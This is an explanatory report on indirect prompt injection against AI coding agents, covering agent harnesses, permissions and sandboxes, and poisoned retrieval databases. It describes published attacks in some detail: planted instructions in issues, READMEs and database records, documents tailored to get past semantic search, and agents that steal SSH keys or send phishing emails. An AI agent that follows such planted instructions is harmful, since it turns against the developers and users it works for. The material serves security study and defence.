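# Indirect prompt injection in AI coding tools through databases, APIs and code repositories

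## How outside text reaches an AI coding assistant

AI coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that help people write software. They run in an editor, in a terminal (the window where a developer types commands) or as an automated service. The developer types a little of the text that an assistant works from, and the assistant fetches the rest from project files, bug reports, documentation, databases and the responses of other programs. People the developer has never met wrote much of this text, and it may contain instructions that the assistant then follows. Security researchers call this problem indirect prompt injection.

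Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide the history of these tools into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, tools such as the first version of GitHub Copilot read little more than the lines around what the developer had just typed, and suggested code to follow. From 2022, chat assistants could write a function from a description in English. Since 2024, the typical product has been an agent, which acts by itself in a loop of reading, choosing a tool, using it and reading the result. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, distinguish agents from completion tools by the size of the job and how much freedom the tool has. Developers use completion to finish a line or a block of code, but they give an agent a whole task, such as finding and fixing a bug. To do the task, the agent can read the entire project and run commands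 on the developer's computer.

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July 2026, in which 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Anthropic's Claude Code led, with about 39% of developers, ahead of GitHub Copilot (21%), OpenAI's Codex (16%) and Cursor (12%). Respondents also estimated that agents had written, on average, about 47% of their previous month's code from start to finish, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which uses the same survey.

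Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a smaller survey, in which 59% of 1,100 respondents used agents at work in late April, up from 31% in 2025. The sample included executives and students, but its full-stack developers gave almost the same answers as everyone else, so the mix of jobs can't explain the gap. Use was climbing fast that year, so the few weeks between the surveys may explain some of it. JetBrains sells coding tools and so has an interest in the subject, but its sample is more than ten times larger and weighted by region, so its 90% figure is probably the better guide.

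### Repositories, issues and pull requests

Developers keep a software project in a repository, a folder of files with a record of the changes made to them. Many repositories are on GitHub, a hosting site. To work on a project, a developer usually clones the repository, which copies it to their own computer, including the files that earlier contributors put there.

On the project's GitHub page, people can open an issue, a numbered post that reports a bug or requests a feature, and others can comment on it. Somebody who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which contains the proposed changes and a description. The project's maintainers discuss it and then accept or reject it. An automated workflow is a list of commands that the hosting service runs when something happens in the repository. Many projects have one that runs the tests on every new pull request.

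Agents already take part in this on a large scale. According to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for the traces that agents leave in files and change records, and estimated that 22% to 29% of them had adopted agents by February 2026. Developers can turn off some of these traces, so the method misses some users.

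### The model, the harness and the loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its context, runs the tools and enforces permissions. The context is all the text the model receives at one step: the maker's instructions, the user's request and everything fetched since. Product names make the model and the harness easy to confuse. According to UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, Claude Code is a harness and Claude Fable 5 is a model that runs in it. The slides also cite a test by the software company LangChain in which changing only the harness raised the score on 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5.

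Robbes and colleagues set out the loop in four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the task.
2. It scans the model's answer for a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to open a certain file, say, or run a certain command.
3. If the tool is a sensitive one, the harness may put an approval prompt to the user, a request to permit the action before the assistant takes it.
4. The harness runs the tool, adds the model's answer and the tool's result to the text it sent before, and sends the whole thing back.

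The loop stops when an answer contains no tool call. In a short example from Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, a user's single request to fix some failing tests takes four rounds. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, which shows three failures. It then calls tools to read two files, and in the third round to make an edit and run the tests again. Finally, it writes a sentence reporting that the tests pass.

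In this loop, nothing on the computer changes until the harness runs a tool, so the harness is where a permission can stop an action. Text also accumulates from round to round. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the text Codex sends in each round begins with the exact text sent in the previous round, and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Something the agent read early on therefore stays in the model's input for every later choice, at least until the context grows too long and the harness replaces the older part with a summary.

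### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer, Mira, helps maintain a small open-source program that turns spreadsheets into invoices. Someone opens an issue reporting that the program crashes on an empty spreadsheet. Mira clones the repository, starts an agent in the project folder and asks it to fix the bug.

**The instruction file.** Before the model receives Mira's request, the harness assembles several pages of text: the maker's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a note about the working folder. It also loads the project's agent instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) describes these files as persistent, project-level instructions that developers write to shape how agents behave. They typically explain how to build the program, which conventions the code follows, and how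 to run the tests. A project can layer several of these files, with one for the whole repository and others for single subfolders.

Mira may not have written any of the text in these files. It comes from people whose changes the maintainers have accepted over the years, and sometimes from earlier agents, which can also draft and update the files. To read it, the agent needs only permission to read files in the project folder, which it has as soon as Mira starts it there.

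The agent now needs the text of the bug report, which is stored as an issue on GitHub's computers. Programs can fetch it through an API, a defined set of requests that one program accepts from another. The agent reaches the API through an MCP server, a connector that gives an assistant access to an outside service using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Maloyan and Namiot explain that an MCP server can offer data to read, ready-made instruction templates and functions to call. The text that an API or other tool returns is called the tool response, and it goes into the context like everything else.

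On a public repository, a stranger may have written that issue, and other strangers may have written the comments below it. The agent fetches the issue using a credential (a key, password or token that grants access to a system), in this case a GitHub token that Mira set up earlier. The token gives the agent access to everything Mira allowed, which may be far more than one issue.

The program reads spreadsheets using a library, a package of code that other people maintain, and the agent checks the library's documentation to see how it handles an empty sheet. This usually works by retrieval. Software searches a store of documents or records, called the retrieval database, and adds to the model's context only the passages that best match the query.

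The library's maintainers wrote most of this text, perhaps with help from volunteers. If the agent searches the open web instead, the text could come from anyone who can publish a page. The agent needs permission to use a search tool, along with some access to the network or the company's document store.

Mira's team also uses an error tracker, a service that collects crash reports from running copies of the program. The agent queries it through a second MCP server, using a second credential, and receives the latest reports of the crash.

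A crash report is mostly written by a machine, but it often includes what the program was handling when it failed, such as the name of a file or the contents of a cell, and that text came from whoever was using the program. Mira's agent needs only read permission to open the report, but it has now read from a system outside both the project folder and GitHub.

Once the cause is more or less clear, the agent opens the faulty source file to edit it. The file contains code and comments that past contributors wrote. Comments are notes for human readers, and the computer skips them when it runs the program, but the model receives them along with the code.

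The agent then changes four lines, using its permission to write for the first time. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but this covers only changes to files. The harness cannot undo an action on a remote database or a live service.

Finally, the agent runs the project's tests in the terminal. Terminal access is by far the broadest permission in the session. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Running the tests also means running whatever code the repository and its libraries contain. The output returns to the agent's context, including any messages that library developers chose to print.

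One test fails, so the agent corrects its edit and reruns the tests. They pass, and the agent writes Mira a short summary. Mira reads the changed lines and opens a pull request.

### Who says yes

After Mira typed her one-sentence request, the number of actions she had to approve depended on a setting. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. Another mode allows edits and common file operations without asking, but still asks about other commands. In Auto mode, a classifier program reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it labels risky, without asking the user. In recent versions, Anthropic has made Auto the default for interactive sessions.

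This is somewhat at odds with what developers say they want. In Stack Overflow's survey, 60% of respondents said they block agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Perhaps many of them change the setting, but for those who don't, a classifier handles most approvals.

A sandbox, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. It limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. But it may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the tool that runs terminal commands. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to supply their own safeguards. If Mira had used Codex with its sandbox on, it would have covered her test run but not the queries to GitHub and the error tracker.

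A coding agent can also run without a developer at the keyboard. On GitHub, a user can assign an issue to an agent's account, and the agent works on it and opens a pull request. An automated workflow can also start an agent whenever a certain event occurs in the repository. Such a CI agent (named for continuous integration, the practice of testing every change automatically) reads the same kinds of text with no person watching. Approval prompts are useless there, and Anthropic advises developers to use the mode that skips them only for these jobs and in other isolated environments.

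By the end of the session, the context contains text from a software company, Mira, her fellow maintainers, the stranger who reported the bug and a customer with an empty spreadsheet. The harness partly organizes this text. In Codex, Bolin writes, each message in the starting context has a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give it. These labels don't reliably show who wrote the text, because harnesses add the project's instruction files to the user's own prompt, whoever wrote them, as Robbes and colleagues note. The model receives all of this, including the labels, as a single run of text.

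Researchers run experiments to find out whether a model keeps to Mira's request when text it has fetched contains different instructions. They usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal.

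## What indirect prompt injection is, and what it is not

Indirect prompt injection is steering a model through instructions placed in content that it reads while working for someone else. Suppose the stranger who reported the crash in Mira's program had added a few sentences to the issue, telling her coding agent to do something she never asked for. Those sentences are the planted instruction, and if the agent reads the issue and acts on them, the stranger has steered a program that was working for Mira.

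A bug report that is merely wrong is not indirect prompt injection, because it contains no instruction. Nothing Mira types herself counts either, even if it is unwise, because the agent is working for her. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never interacts directly with Mira's assistant and may not know that she exists.

### How the idea developed

The earliest examples were direct. On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Goodside asked it to translate English text into French, but the text contained a different instruction, which GPT-3 followed even when the request warned that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

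Willison was worried about products that developers were already building by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending the result to GPT-3 as one string. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to post nonsense and reveal its original instructions.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker doesn't type instructions to the model directly, but places them in material that an application will probably fetch, such as a web page or an email. They showed that the attack worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications they built. In most cases, the model kept following the planted instruction for the rest of the conversation.

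They also tried it on GitHub Copilot, which at that time could only suggest code, not run it. A planted instruction in an imported package could influence the suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger programs. Today's agents read whole projects and can run commands in a terminal, so the same weakness can do harm in more ways.

### The argument from a single stream

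Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. The usual argument that injection is more than a bug in a few careless products goes like this:

1. Everything the model receives at one step, whoever wrote it, arrives as a single sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in the way the model processes that sequence enforces the origin of any part of it.
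3. Training gives the model a tendency to put its maker's and user's instructions first, but a tendency can fail.
4. So an outsider who gets text into the sequence has some chance that the model will follow it.

The model receives its input as one sequence, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points to the model's first step, which converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the later steps work on. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from Mira's request or from a stranger's bug report. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the word belongs to an instruction or to material it should only process. *ASIDE* notes that elsewhere in computing, engineers keep memory that holds runnable code apart from memory that holds data, and that much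 of computer security depends on this separation.

One objection is that the missing boundary already exists. The harness labels each message's role with special markers, and an outsider shouldn't be able to write genuine ones. If the markers show where every passage came from, a well-trained model could learn never to follow instructions in a tool response.

The objection is partly right, because models do resist plain attempts. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, had agents summarize a web page containing a planted instruction to send a secret file to an outside server. With a standard version of the attack, one small open model sent the file in 26% of attempts, and every other model sent it in at most 2%.

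But Ye and colleagues also looked at what the markers do inside a model, and their results weaken the objection. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognize which marker surrounded a passage. The training passages were identical apart from the markers, so the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. They then put real user messages inside the markers for tool output. On average, across four models, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. The models apparently identified the source of a passage by its style, and the marker made little difference.

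This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted instruction registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the largest commercial models may distinguish the roles better.

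Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Illusion of Role Separation* whether training teaches models to tell the roles apart or only to memorize familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is mostly memorization. If they are right, a low success rate for well-known attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail.

Zverev and colleagues tested this diagnosis more directly. If models are vulnerable because instructions and data look alike from the first step, making them look different there should help. Their modified model applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that comes from data, so "delete" in a bug report has a different embedding from "delete" in a request. They compared it with unmodified models that already had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The change cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to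 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on a set of code tasks, without any training on examples of attacks. On a harder test, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%. These were small models answering single requests, but the results support the diagnosis and also show that a built-in distinction doesn't stop every attack.

Better markers also can't protect against malicious project instruction files. These files arrive as part of the user's own prompt, so a model that handled every marker correctly would still follow any instructions in them.

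### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, a malicious visitor can type something that the database treats as a further command. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the username separately, so the database never treats the username as a command.

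Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs, but it still followed instructions planted in the data. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea" how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought such parameterized prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models of the time.

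According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison had become dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a cure. A database handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to favor instructions or highlight the data for it, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two.

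David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organizations to reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack instead of waiting for a fix. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases without protecting them, and he fears that the pattern will repeat with language models.

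His claim that injection may never go away is a cautiously worded forecast about a technology that is still changing. For coding agents, the analogy fails in a second way. A username should never act as a command, but Mira wants her agent to take guidance from text that other people wrote, such as a bug report that describes what to fix or project documentation that explains how to run the tests. A parameterized prompt that reduced all of this text to inert data would make the agent much less useful.

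### Neighboring problems

If a model took instructions only from its maker and its user, indirect prompt injection would disappear, but several related problems would remain.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting past the safety rules that a maker has trained into a model, and which is usually done by the user. If Mira coaxes her agent into writing a virus it should refuse to write, she has jailbroken it, but nobody has injected anything. Willison (2024) complained that people kept mixing up the two terms. By his definition, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires somebody to join trusted text to untrusted text. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* separates them by target, with injection overriding a developer's instructions and jailbreaking bypassing the model's safety mechanisms. The two can overlap,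 and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injection. But an attacker who targets a coding agent often doesn't need a jailbreak, because such agents routinely read files and send data over the network.

False information would still be a problem even if a model took orders only from its user. If someone edits the documentation of Mira's spreadsheet library so that it misstates how a function handles an empty sheet, her agent may retrieve the passage and write a bad fix. The agent would be doing what Mira asked but relying on false information.

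Indirect prompt injection also differs from training data poisoning, in which an attacker plants data where a company will collect it to train a model. Poisoning damages the model itself, so the damage remains wherever the model is used. Greshake and colleagues point out that injection takes less skill and requires almost no control over the model or knowledge of it. Injection works only while the planted text is in the model's context, although an assistant that saves notes between sessions can bring the text back.

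Malicious tool descriptions are much more closely related, and they fit the definition of indirect prompt injection. An MCP server describes its functions so that the model can choose among them, and a dishonest supplier can put instructions in those descriptions. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the places where earlier research had shown indirect injection to work. A malicious description comes from the supplier of a connector that Mira chose to install, whereas a malicious tool response can bring her a stranger's text even when the connector's supplier is honest.

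Ordinary malware is code that does harm when it runs, whether or not a model reads it. Some cases look like injection because an agent sets off the code. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put harmful code into projects' test and configuration files, and agents triggered it by running the tests as the user had asked. Under the definition used here, that code is malware, because it contains no instructions for a model and would have run the same way if a person had started the tests.

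### Setup advice that looks honest

Malicious installation instructions are harder to classify. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, altered projects' setup files so that an agent following them would install the wrong package, or the right one from an untrusted source. They treat this as related to but separate from indirect prompt injection, calling it a "complementary surface". Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, also planted ordinary-looking text in README files, the introductory documents that come with most projects. They call this instruction injection because agents can't tell such text from legitimate setup guidance.

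Asking what the user delegated mostly resolves the disagreement. A user who tells an agent to set up a project has asked it to follow the project's setup instructions. If those instructions name the wrong package, the agent is still doing its job with bad information, and the case resembles the false documentation. Kao and colleagues wrote READMEs that instructed the agent to send a private file elsewhere. That is injection, because no reasonable reading of "install this" includes sending the file. The distinction will sometimes be unclear, since whoever writes a README largely decides what installing the project involves.

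### Defining an attack by its victim

Some projects write notes to AI agents and hide them from human readers. Nakibly and Babo (2026) found such notes in their census of hidden text on GitHub, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, and could not tell from the wording alone whether a note was hostile. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring a tool, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

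Nakibly and Babo therefore count a hidden note as an attack if it tries to turn somebody else's agent against the person or project that agent works for, whoever wrote the note. A repository owner who plants instructions against visitors' agents is an attacker, but one who plants the same text to test their own agent is not. Nakibly and Babo also exclude declared security tests that can do no harm. They still count text that merely claims to be a test while asking an agent to run commands, because an attacker could easily make the same claim.

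Under this rule, notes that a project's agents leave for one another, for example to claim a task, are not injections. The agents belong to the people who wrote the notes, so nobody else is steering them and there is no victim. If an outsider posted a convincing copy of such a note, it would be an injection, and also an attack if it worked against the project.

A README that promotes its own product is harder to classify. Nakibly and Babo found one project with instructions for every agent to put the project's promotional header on files it creates, even in other people's projects. This is indirect prompt injection in the plain sense, since an outsider is steering an agent that works for somebody else. Nakibly and Babo don't count it as an attack, but as "content override", their category for text that steers what an agent writes to benefit the text's author. Developers who find the header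 in their own files might well consider it an attack.

The definition's weak point is that somebody has to decide what the victim's interests are, which requires knowing whose agent will read the text. The definition still seems better than judging the text by its wording or author. It works best alongside the broader notion, with "injection" for the mechanism and "attack" for its use against someone.

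### Read, followed, permitted

A planted instruction can do harm only if the assistant reads it and acts on it, and the harness, sandbox and credentials allow the action. Mira's agent will almost certainly read the bug report, because she asked it to fix that bug, but it may never open another poisoned file in the project. An instruction to send a file to a stranger's server fails if the sandbox blocks that address.

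A user can also give the permission an attack needs, by running code the assistant wrote. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated a user who gave a coding assistant social media posts and asked for a program to analyze them. One post contained a planted instruction, and the assistant wrote a program with a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attacker. The assistant didn't run anything itself, so the harm would have come when the user accepted the program and ran it.

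The links combine by multiplication:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(followed | read) × P(permitted | read and followed)

The vertical bar means "given that". As an invented example, suppose the assistant reads the planted text in 50% of sessions, tries to follow it in 20% of those, and has the necessary permission in 30% of the sessions where it tries. The probability of harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. Out of 100 sessions, the assistant would read the text in 50 and try to follow it in 10, and 3 would end in harm.

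Each probability after the first applies only to sessions that got past the previous link. If a harness allows 90% of the actions agents attempt, it would still be wrong to use 0.9 in the formula, because most of those actions are harmless edits and test runs. The harness might block nearly all the actions an attacker wants, or the attacker might have chosen one that it always allows.

Day and colleagues at the bank Capital One report their results similarly. They planted an instruction to run a harmless script, then asked an agent to explain what various projects did. In 373 sessions with the most simply organized projects, the agent opened the file containing the instruction 92.1% of the time. It ran the script in 47.6% of those sessions, for an overall success rate of 44.0%. They used a permissive harness setting, so the experiment doesn't show how often a stricter one would have intervened.

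An agent can also follow planted instructions only in part. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that handle tasks such as bank payments, and counts an agent as complying only if it acts after exposure to the planted text. The paper counts a payment to the attacker's account as compliance even if the subject line is wrong. AgentDojo's official check does not, because it requires the agent to achieve the attacker's whole goal. The same behavior can therefore produce two different attack success rates.

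A low success rate per session can also be misleading, because the risk accumulates over many sessions. If sessions are independent, the invented rate of 3% gives a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of at least one success in 100 sessions. If better training cut the share of sessions in which the model follows the text from 20% to 2%, that chance would still be about 26%. Real sessions are not independent, since a model that has ignored a particular text once will probably ignore it again, but an attacker can try a different text.

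## Poisoned records in the databases an assistant searches

A company's document store can hold millions of passages, but an assistant answering a question reads only the handful that search software picks. An attacker who plants an instruction in the database first needs the assistant to read it, and that depends mostly on how the search works.

### How retrieval picks a passage

Many retrieval databases search by meaning instead of matching words. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. *RAGPoison* (2025), by the security company Snyk, demonstrates this with *Alice in Wonderland*. Snyk used software to split the book into 179 sections and store a vector of 384 numbers for each. A search for "Alice siblings" found the opening scene, in which Alice sits by her sister, although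 the word "siblings" doesn't appear there.

When a question comes in, the software turns it into a vector as well and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a passage's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The software then adds the k best-scoring passages to the model's context, where k is a small number the developer has chosen.

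Suppose Mira's team keeps notes about its spreadsheet library in such a database, with k = 3. Somebody has added a note about chart colors that also asks AI assistants to end every answer with a joke. These are invented scores for two questions:

| Passage | "What happens with an empty sheet?" | "How do I change a chart's colors?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an empty sheet | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Errors from missing cells | 0.74 | 0.28 |
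| Opening a file | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Types of chart | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Chart colors (poisoned) | 0.29 | 0.78 |

For the question about empty sheets, the three highest-scoring passages enter the context. The poisoned note ranks last and is left out, so the model never receives the request for a joke, however persuasive it is. The note would have needed a score above 0.66, the third-best, to be included. For the question about colors, the note ranks first.

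Coding assistants differ in how much they rely on this kind of search. Heule, Jia and Jain write in *Improving agent with semantic search* that Cursor's agent uses the company's own embedding model alongside exact text search. GitHub reported in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) that the Copilot agent gained a similar tool in March 2026 and finished tasks in 2% less time with it. Kuba Rogut of the search company turbopuffer said in a talk on AI Engineer's site (2026) that Claude Code searched files directly by default, because repeated file searches had worked better than the vector database in an early version. But even an agent that searches project files directly may use an MCP server to query a documentation service or a company database, which has its own way of choosing text.

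### How a record becomes poisoned

Many databases routinely store text written by strangers. When a customer fills in a feedback form, the application saves the comment as a new row, and an assistant that later looks up the customer receives the comment with everything else. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, built a test agent for the security company Trend Micro to study this route. In one scenario, an attacker who can only fill in a form plants an instruction in a customer's record. When a customer service worker asks for a summary of that customer's purchases, the agent instead sends out a phishing email that looks like an internal security notice.

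Retrieval databases also copy documents that other people maintain, such as wikis and public code repositories, so anyone who can edit the original may get text into the copy. Context7, a service that supplies coding assistants with up-to-date library documentation, let library maintainers add instructions for assistants and didn't check them, according to SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants*. An attacker could have registered a fake library, added malicious instructions and waited for a developer's assistant to look it up.

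The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, lists versions up to 2.1.2 as vulnerable. According to the entry, a routine request for documentation could have led a connected agent to send the developer's credentials to an attacker and delete files. The service had more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*.

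An attacker may also be able to write to the store directly. Snyk points out that Qdrant, the vector database in its *Alice* example, requires no login by default. Normally the software computes a passage's vector from its text, so a note about charts turns up for questions about charts. An attacker who writes directly to the store, rather than through a form or a wiki, can also supply the vector, so the text no longer has to be relevant to the question.

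Snyk added 274,944 poisoned entries to the book's 179 sections in about 80 seconds. When a user then asked for the cat's name, Google's Gemini 2.0 gave the attacker's reply. Gemini 2.5 received the same planted text but didn't follow it. Snyk recommends requiring a login and letting only the system compute vectors. These measures would stop this attack, but not a poisoned form or wiki page.

### Planting a false answer

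In the best-known early experiment on poisoned retrieval, *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in three public collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts each. They picked 100 factual questions for each collection, chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five texts supporting it. The attacker couldn't see the database or query the language model, and in the main version couldn't query the search software either. The system retrieved five texts per question, and an attack counted as a success if the model gave the chosen wrong answer.

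Planting false facts succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three collections when the model was Google's PaLM 2. Without the attack, the same system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. Zou and colleagues also tried planting an explicit instruction to give the wrong answer, written so that the search could find it. This succeeded less often in every collection, at 62%, 93% and 71%.

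The main attack, like the false documentation in the previous section, is not indirect prompt injection, but the result matters here because it shows that a tiny number of texts can dominate a search through millions. The texts only have to compete for the top few places on one question, so the size of the database makes little difference.

The design also favored the attacker. The system retrieved five texts, so the five planted ones could fill every place, leaving the model with no legitimate text to compare them with. When the system retrieved more than five, the results included legitimate texts and the attack's success rate fell. The attacker also knew exactly which questions the user would ask. An attacker could plausibly predict a common factual question, but a developer's request about their own code is harder to predict.

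### Why plain planted text was seldom retrieved

Most early experiments on planted instructions did not test whether an assistant's search would find them. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper by Chang, Bao and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes the usual shortcuts. In some tests, the user asked the assistant to answer the latest email, which was the malicious one. In others, the collection contained only the malicious text. Such tests measure only whether a model follows an instruction it has read.

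Chang and colleagues included the search step in their test. They sampled 100 ordinary questions from each of 11 standard collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For every question, they added one malicious document and checked whether it reached the top five search results. A plain planted instruction never reached the top five in any collection. An instruction telling a model how to reply has little in common with a question about, say, personal finance, so legitimate documents about finance rank above it.

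Attackers can do better than plain instructions by tailoring a poisoned document to a particular question. When Chang and colleagues did this, the search retrieved the document nearly every time in most collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in the harder ones. Large collections were no safer than small ones. The attack was harder where many legitimate documents closely matched the question. In one collection of web passages, the fifth-best match among legitimate documents scored 0.82 on average when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

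A document tailored to one embedding model often failed against another, so Chang and colleagues suspect that a real attacker would have to know or guess which model the target uses. They also tested three simple defenses at the search stage, including rewording the user's question. Rewording lowered retrieval of the attacker's documents by less than 10% in most collections, and an attacker who expected it could make up the loss.

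The researchers' end-to-end tests used a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They chose one employee's mailbox, generated ten questions its owner might ask, and added one malicious email for each question. The agents could search the mailbox, send messages, look up contacts and run programs. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

The tailored emails reached the agent in almost every run, so the results differ because of what happened afterward. A single agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a program that stole the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in 2% to 4% of attempts. But it sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in more than 90% of attempts when the planted instruction told it to.

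Splitting the work among several agents removed most of the protection against the key theft, which then succeeded in 72% to 80% of attempts. Chang and colleagues suggest this happened because the agent running the program saw only a request from another agent, not the malicious email or the user's question. When they skipped the search and put the planted instruction directly into the context, as earlier researchers had done, the success rate in this setup was 58%. Testing without the search can therefore understate the danger of an attack as well as overstate it.

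Ten questions about one mailbox are a small sample, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The retrieval result probably holds up better because it depends on the search software, not the language model. But Chang and colleagues tested only embedding-based searches, not hybrid searches, which also match words, or rerankers, which are models that rescore the first results before choosing the final ones.

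### Searches over code and documentation

A reranker did not help in a later test on code. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) started with a database of 12,053 repaired functions, the kind of examples a coding assistant might consult to write safer programs. They added 85 working functions, each containing a security flaw of a chosen type, and asked for code that did the same job as each one. All 85 were in the top three results after both the search and the reranking. Three open models, with 9 to 16 billion parameters, then reproduced the chosen flaw in 80% to 93% of cases.

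Adding security advice to the model's context reduced this to between 40% and 71%. The advice hardly affected the search, which still returned 84 of the 85 functions for the one model reported in detail. The models copied some flaws less often than others. Without the advice, all three copied an unsafe way of loading stored data in only 5 of 10 cases.

The questions in this experiment closely matched the planted functions, which helps the attacker. An earlier study, *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), compared attackers who knew the user's request with attackers who saw only the database. On its measure of how much the planted flaws reduced the security of the generated code, attackers who knew the request scored 0.42 with just seven planted examples, while those who didn't scored 0.09 even after adding one vulnerable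 example for every five entries in the database.

An attacker has less need to know a developer's exact request when many developers ask about the same thing. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) poisoned documentation for popular Python, Rust and JavaScript libraries so that an assistant would recommend a package the attacker chose. The attacker knew typical questions but not the victim's own. The attack succeeded more than half the time for some widely used libraries, including the plotting library matplotlib, and could work with as little as 0.01% of the database poisoned. The user still had to install and run the package.

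These three studies test whether bad code or a bad recommendation spreads. Chang and colleagues do test whether an agent carries out an instruction, but only over email. Together, these studies make it likely that a planted instruction could reach a coding agent through a documentation search, but they don't give a success rate.

### The Supabase support ticket

An assistant can also query a database without similarity search. If a developer asks for the latest support tickets, the database returns the newest rows regardless of their content, so an attacker who has just filed a ticket doesn't need to make it outrank other records.

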